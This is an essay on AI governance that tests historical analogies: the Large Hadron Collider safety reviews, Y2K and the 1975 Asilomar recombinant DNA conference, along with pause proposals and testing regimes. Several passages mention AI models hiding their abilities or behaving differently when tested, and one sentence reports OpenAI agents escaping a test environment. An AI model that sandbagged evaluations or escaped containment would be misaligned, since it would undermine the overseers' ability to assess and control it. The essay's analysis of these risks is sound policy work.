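The collider reviews look like a model for AI. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, physicists published a detailed argument that it was safe, critics criticized it, and anyone could read both sides. Some researchers want a similar requirement for AI, which they call "affirmative safety". As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* explains, developers would have to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance, as operators of nuclear power plants do.

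AI has no equivalent of the established physics, or of the natural test that cosmic rays had already provided. As AI Impacts points out, nobody has met an intelligence more capable than all humans, and there is no well-established theory of how one would behave.

Developers use tests instead. Under the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI tested each model in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act on its own. It rated the risk in each from low to critical and used the highest of the four as the model's overall rating. Häggström sees three problems with such tests. They can't cover every situation the model will meet. A capable model might hide its abilities, so testers can trust the results only if they already know the model is not deceiving them. And the staff who run the tests are exposed to the model before anyone knows whether it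 is safe. Unlike gold nuclei, a model may behave differently when someone is watching. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, another signatory of the July statement, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

Both sides cite this gap in knowledge. Those who favour caution argue that if nobody can show a superintelligence would be safe, nobody should build one. Those who doubt the danger can answer that without a theory, predictions of extinction are guesswork. Newport instead holds, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI, in which case a safety review would have nothing to examine.

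A new medicine raises the same disagreement. If nobody has tested it for side effects, its maker can truthfully say there is no evidence that it is harmful, and a doctor can truthfully say there is no evidence that it is safe. They disagree only about who has to prove what. The law requires the company to prove safety first, because a harmful drug can kill many people before anyone notices.

There is a good case for treating superintelligence the same way, because extinction could not be reversed, while a delay could end as soon as the evidence improved. But the lack of a theory undermines a confident estimate of 90% as much as a confident estimate of zero, so it is not evidence that the risk is high. People who want proof of safety also need to say what proof they would accept. If no evidence would be enough, they are asking for a permanent ban and should defend that position.

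AI Impacts describes another case where, as with AI, there is no theory to settle the dispute. Since about 2005, researchers who search for signals from other civilisations have argued over whether to send messages of their own, which might attract hostile visitors. In 2007 a committee drafted a rule that an international body should decide, but nobody adopted it. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. Neither side could prove its case and the argument is still unresolved, but people who wanted to go ahead sent another message in 2017.

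AI developers could still follow the physicists' approach to the collider reviews by listing the conditions for a disaster, assuming the worst where they are unsure, and publishing the argument early enough for outsiders to find mistakes. Kent wanted a limit on risk settled in advance, and Dawn Song of Meta also argued for early preparation when signing the July statement, writing that a way of slowing AI "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Song's argument requires only a reasonable chance that tools for slowing AI will one day be useful, not an estimate of the danger.

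### Y2K as proof that mobilisation works

Y2K appeals to people who want action on AI because the work was finished in time. In the post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a specialist in software maintenance contrasts Y2K with Covid-19, for which humanity "received a solid F", and hopes that preventing a disastrous AI will be more like Y2K. The post overstates the danger by calling Y2K a "similarly inevitable catastrophe". Many large organisations would have been in serious trouble without repairs, but civilisation was not at risk, and places that started late did surprisingly well. Y2K is good evidence that organisations can cooperate to fix a fault, but weaker evidence that they can prevent a catastrophe.

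The Y2K story shows how a warning led to action. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they would not approve their accounts without proof that essential systems would keep running. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems could handle the new dates. Managers therefore had reasons to act even if they doubted the danger. Auditors and insurers might be able to put similar pressure on AI companies, and some of the researchers in the nuclear review recommend outside audits and compulsory insurance.

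But engineers working on Y2K knew exactly what was wrong with a two-digit year and how to repair it. Nobody has an equally clear account of what might go wrong inside a superintelligence, or a repair that experts agree would work. The Y2K deadline was also fixed, so managers could plan backwards from it and know when they had finished. There is no agreed date for the arrival of superhuman AI. Michael Tontchev of Meta expects superhuman systems within 3 to 10 years, while Newport thinks the leading companies can't build them.

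The post on Y2K adds two more differences. An engineer could set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen without repairs, but no one can safely create an uncontrolled superintelligence to see what it does. Repaired computers also stayed repaired because the date fault did not adapt, whereas a virus does and an AI trying to escape might.

Incentives differ too. A bank that fixed its own Y2K bugs protected itself, whatever other banks did. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and everyone would still be exposed to the systems those rivals built. This is why the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want an international agreement, which Y2K hardly needed. One of them, Ullas Gargi of Meta, prefers the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a model. That case is closer to AI in that countries had to act together, but as with Y2K, they knew what was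 causing the damage and what to stop using.

Y2K is a good model for one part of the AI problem. Song reports that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Programmers can find and repair these weaknesses one at a time, as they did with Y2K date errors, though attackers will keep looking for new ones. A similar campaign to repair essential software before such agents become widespread would reduce the harm an AI could do, but it would not make the AI itself trustworthy.

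### Loeb's lesson about dependence

Loeb draws a different lesson from Y2K. He says we can't learn from it whether AI will end the world, and asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards might cause trouble in thirty years. Two-digit dates once looked harmless too, and by the 1990s people who had never used a computer relied on systems that contained them.

American officials understood this at the time. At the first hearing on Y2K in the House of Representatives, in 1996, several witnesses called it an "infrastructure issue". The Senate's special committee devoted its first hearing to utilities and the electricity grid. In 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting essential services, which warned that automated and connected systems were creating "new vulnerabilities". Loeb thinks the same may now be happening with AI, so that even people who refuse to use it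 come to depend on it.

This argument holds up better than the others once the Y2K story is corrected, because it requires only that the fault was real and widespread, whether the repairs prevented a catastrophe or just a difficult few months. The comparison is imperfect, since the date fault followed a simple rule and AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to predict or reproduce. If anything, that makes dependence on AI more worrying, especially where many companies rely on the same few models and would share any fault.

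The Y2K story supports modest, practical caution. A bank or hospital can keep a record of where it uses AI, as many organisations first did for their software because of Y2K, and make sure its staff can still do essential work by hand. Both steps would be useful even if Newport is right that AI companies can't build superintelligence.

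## Is the Asilomar conference a model for governing AI?

The Asilomar conference is a poor model for governing AI as a whole, because most of the conditions that helped the biologists in 1975 are missing. The biologists were few, most worked in public institutions, and they soon learned from experiments how dangerous their work was. The leading AI companies are wealthy rivals, and nobody can yet test a superintelligence in the same way. Some of the story applies to AI, especially the local hearings and laws that popular versions leave out.

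### Four lessons from one meeting

People who want to slow AI cite the biologists' moratorium. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank whose president is Max Tegmark, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI gave the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA as its example of an earlier pause. FLI added that scientists had halted such experiments in the "60's and 70's", although the technique did not exist until the early 1970s. More recently, Crowcroft's *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI* compared AI with recombinant DNA and called it "too dangerous to let loose".

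Others cite Asilomar to show that researchers can regulate themselves. In January 2017 FLI brought AI researchers and business leaders to the same conference centre. FLI chose the venue deliberately, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*. FLI explained in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that it wanted to find out whether the field had a shared vision, and that it had condensed a long list of existing opinions into draft principles. The meeting produced 23 voluntary rules, the Asilomar AI Principles.

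A third lesson is that fears fade once work resumes. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that the fear of "Frankenstein-type microbes" seems to have been "greatly overstated". People who doubt warnings about AI can easily extend this to AI, although Imperiale and Casadevall do not. They call Asilomar a "remarkable success story".

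Critics of the meeting draw a fourth lesson, that experts decided a public question among themselves. According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), the historian Luis Campos said at an anniversary conference he helped organise in 2025 that people remember the 1975 meeting as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

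Versions of the Asilomar story differ partly in where they end. A version that ends with the vote in February 1975 is about scientists taking responsibility. One that continues into the 1980s is about feared harms that didn't happen, and one that focuses on the guest list is about exclusion.

### What Hurlbut and Jasanoff think the story conceals

The fullest criticism came in 2015, when biologists were discussing how to govern CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, warned against using "Asilomar-in-memory", their name for the celebrated version of the conference, as a guide. Paul Berg had written that the meeting let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". The three scholars objected to two assumptions in that statement: that scientists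 have a right to push research to its limits, and that only physical danger justifies stopping them.

Jasanoff and her co-authors argue that the choice of question at Asilomar determined who could answer it. Biologists are the obvious experts on keeping microbes inside a laboratory, but farmers and ecologists have as much to say about whether to plant engineered crops and who should own the seeds. Participants did not discuss releasing organisms on purpose, and nobody from the developing world attended. When companies later sold genetically modified crops, protesters destroyed test plots, consumers organised boycotts and governments restricted imports. Jasanoff and her co-authors see this as the public reopening questions that the scientists had closed.

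They also dispute that the meeting won public trust. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later added a few public representatives to its advisory committee. When the Human Genome Project began, James Watson set aside money to study its ethics, explaining that people might otherwise take him for "a closet eugenicist". Scientists would not have needed to keep adding safeguards if self-regulation had created lasting trust.

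For the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is the habit of scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. He writes that this habit may secure scientists' freedom for a while, but in the end it has produced "reactive distrust". In another anniversary essay, Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan suggested that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to take the public's concerns seriously, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

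The critics are right that the agenda was narrow, as the organisers acknowledged. It is harder to prove that this led to the later fight over engineered crops. The first engineered plants were still years away in 1975, and nobody knows whether a broader meeting would have prevented the dispute.

Jasanoff and her co-authors want to replace expert summits with a process in which the public helps set the agenda and revisits it as experience accumulates. They take this idea from a 1996 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. For example, a town planning a bypass might first ask how to make it safe, then learn that most of the traffic is local and ask whether it needs a bypass at all. A single consultation on road safety would not reach that second question. Jasanoff and her co-authors also want refusing a technology to be a possible outcome. Germany's national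 ethics council considered this option in 2011, when 11 members wanted to forbid genetic testing of embryos before implantation. The majority of 13 favoured allowing it under strict conditions, and parliament agreed with them.

For gene editing, Saha and colleagues proposed a "global observatory" that would make public debate "more robust and inclusive" without giving policy advice. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) wanted scientists to examine their own practices alongside other scholars and people of varied political and religious backgrounds. Such discussion would probably improve the questions that governments ask. But a body that gives no advice could not decide whether a company may train its next model, and companies will not wait for the discussion to end.

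### What the defenders say

Defenders of Asilomar point first to speed. The NIH issued its guidelines sixteen months after the meeting, while Congress passed no law. Imperiale and Casadevall add that even private companies followed the guidelines, and that officials tightened some rules and relaxed others. The research went on to produce insulin and vaccines. Quartz reports that Berg also thought the journalists at the meeting had encouraged responsible public discussion, although many scientists had feared that publicity would hold back their work.

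The record on public trust is more mixed. The United States never banned the research, but neither the meeting nor the guidelines reassured the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the biologists' self-policing "a small part of a much larger process". Cambridge's board of citizens met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and heard scientists debate rival safety rules, knowing that the city might ban the research if the board failed to agree. Civic groups in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other places also worked out local rules. Many biologists resented the hearings, but the hearings may have produced some of the trust that defenders credit to Asilomar.

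Imperiale has doubts about repeating the meeting. He told Michigan Public (2025) that in 1975 "a very tiny number of people" did this work, so they could more or less keep it under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he now believes that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

The organisers of the 2025 conference tried to answer the critics. About 300 people from six continents attended, including students, regulators and artists, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The agenda covered biological weapons, which David Baltimore had ruled out of discussion in 1975, and the use of AI in biology. Participants could also write separate statements, called "entreaties", which needed at least 30 named supporters to be published. This gave dissenters an alternative to a single show of hands like the one in 1975.

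Not everyone was satisfied. The campaigner Naomi Kosmehl attended, and her account, *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025), has the subtitle "Move fast, don't ask questions". Inviting a more varied group does not by itself give people outside the conference a say in its decisions, and Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) found that the relation between the participants and the public had partly stayed the same.

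### From gene splicing to the AI principles

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024, Journal of Digital Social Research) traces the long line of Asilomar-style events to which the 2017 AI principles belong. In 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had addressed the original meeting, organised a follow-up. Many of the original organisers came, and the participants concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become polarised, assurances about containment had not calmed the dispute over genetically modified food, and scientists now had commercial conflicts of interest. Scientists still kept using the model, with a wider range of experts, for synthetic biology, climate engineering and human gene editing.

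Blue and Hogan argue that the AI principles promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now, and so draw attention away from present harms such as surveillance and bias. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi offer little support for the claim about attention, since headlines about existential risk did not consistently make readers less worried about immediate harms. Blue and Hogan also object that FLI chose who could attend, and that prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent.

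Berg's own view lends support to their third criticism, that the process strengthened the industry's control. He wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on regulation early, because once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late". By that standard, the chance to do this for AI had passed well before 2017.

This criticism fits the 2023 letter less well. FLI did ask the laboratories to help write safety rules, but it also wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It called for new regulators, legal liability for harm, and a government moratorium if the companies would not pause, whereas the biologists had mostly hoped to keep legislators out.

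The principles are also much vaguer than the 1975 rules. The biologists specified, for example, which experiments needed air locks, and an inspector could check for those. One of the AI principles is that advanced AI should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", and it would be hard to tell whether a company had met that standard. By 2023 FLI itself was complaining that this level of planning was "not happening".

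### Which conditions hold for AI in 2026?

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with genetic engineering and three other technologies for RAND, an American research organisation. He found that in both AI and genetic engineering, the researchers themselves often raise the alarm and look to national and international bodies for guidance. He also found three differences: AI has both military and civilian uses, genetic engineers nearly always work with physical material that someone can monitor, and the biologists broadly agreed that the risks were meaningful. He concluded that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without similar agreement, and noted that the industry "promptly ignored" the one proposed in 2023. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that Elon Musk signed the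 letter proposing that moratorium and then launched an AI company.

The fuller history weakens two of these differences, though others matter more. Recombinant DNA did have military uses, and Soviet scientists reportedly pursued them. The biologists also agreed less about the danger than Vermeer suggests, since Berg's committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk. The biologists still agreed to wait while they learned more, and AI researchers could do the same without first agreeing on how large the danger is.

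| Condition | Biologists in 1975 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small field | Yes | Only for the most capable systems |
| Public funding that gives rules force | Yes, for most of the research | No |
| Little commercial pressure | Partly | No |
| Physical containment | Yes, though weaker than expected | For chips, but hardly for software |
| Experiments that soon measure the risk | Yes, for most of the research | For some present dangers, but not for superintelligence |

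FLI argued in 2023 that its pause concerned "a very small pool of actors", and only a few companies build the most capable systems today. But even a rule that nearly everyone keeps can fail. In 2015 Berg helped organise an Asilomar-style meeting on editing human embryos. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it. He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence, but the children had already been born. If one company secretly broke a pause on AI, punishing it afterwards might be no use.

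The NIH could cut off an institution's grants, but AI companies raise their own money. A law could replace the threat of losing grants, and the European Union has already passed one, the AI Act. Legislation is a reasonable substitute, but relying on it means giving up the idea that researchers can govern themselves.

Commercial pressure was already affecting biology in 1975. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), the historian Doogab Yi writes that Stanford filed its patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium. The university claimed that owning the patent would help it keep the technique safe. Yi finds little evidence that it did, because scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, soon broke the NIH guidelines while racing to clone the insulin gene. If the prospects of a young industry could lead academics to break rules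 enforced through their grants, voluntary principles are unlikely to restrain companies that already compete for customers and investors.

Containment is also harder for software. Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment. Biologists could weaken their bacteria so that they would struggle outside the laboratory, but there is no obvious way to do the same to a stolen AI model. Vermeer expects governments to have more success controlling chips, because they are physical, but he warns that even this would fail if people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

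Finally, the biologists could start with strict rules and relax them as harmless experiments accumulated. This works when early mistakes are small and each experiment resembles the last. AI developers can test whether a current model can break into a computer, and could adjust their precautions accordingly. But several years without incident with today's models would provide little evidence about the safety of a much more capable one, especially if that model behaved differently when tested.

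### What survives of each lesson

The Asilomar episode still supports the claim that researchers can pause, because the biologists put off experiments that they wanted to do and that many of them thought safe. But they put off only a short list of experiments, for about seven months, until a meeting that Berg's committee had called for when it proposed the pause. FLI asked for a pause of similar length but wanted it to produce rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", whereas the Asilomar rules were educated guesses that the biologists expected to correct. An AI pause closer to the real precedent would name particular kinds of training, set a date for reconsidering them and begin with provisional rules. It would also need government backing, as "Pacing the Frontier" recognises.

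Of the arguments drawn from Asilomar, the one for self-regulation is the weakest. Lawyers had warned the biologists about lawsuits, Congress was considering legislation, and the NIH controlled their grants. The organisers of the 2017 AI meeting used the same venue and also invited experts, but no one faced comparable pressure to comply.

Fears about recombinant DNA faded for good reason, since scientists built up a long record of harmless experiments. Resuming work on AI will be reassuring only if it produces equally good evidence. The dispute over genetically modified crops also suggests that people may keep objecting to a technology after scientists are satisfied it is safe, because they have other concerns besides safety.

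The critics are right that experts kept most of the public out of the meeting, but Cambridge's citizens soon gained real power over the research. They allowed it, added laboratory inspections, and left the city with rules that later helped its biotechnology companies. This is better evidence for public oversight than anything that happened at Asilomar, and it answers the fear that ordinary people would ban what they did not understand. Cambridge's approach would be difficult to copy for AI, because a city can inspect laboratories within its borders but not a system built elsewhere and used all over the world.
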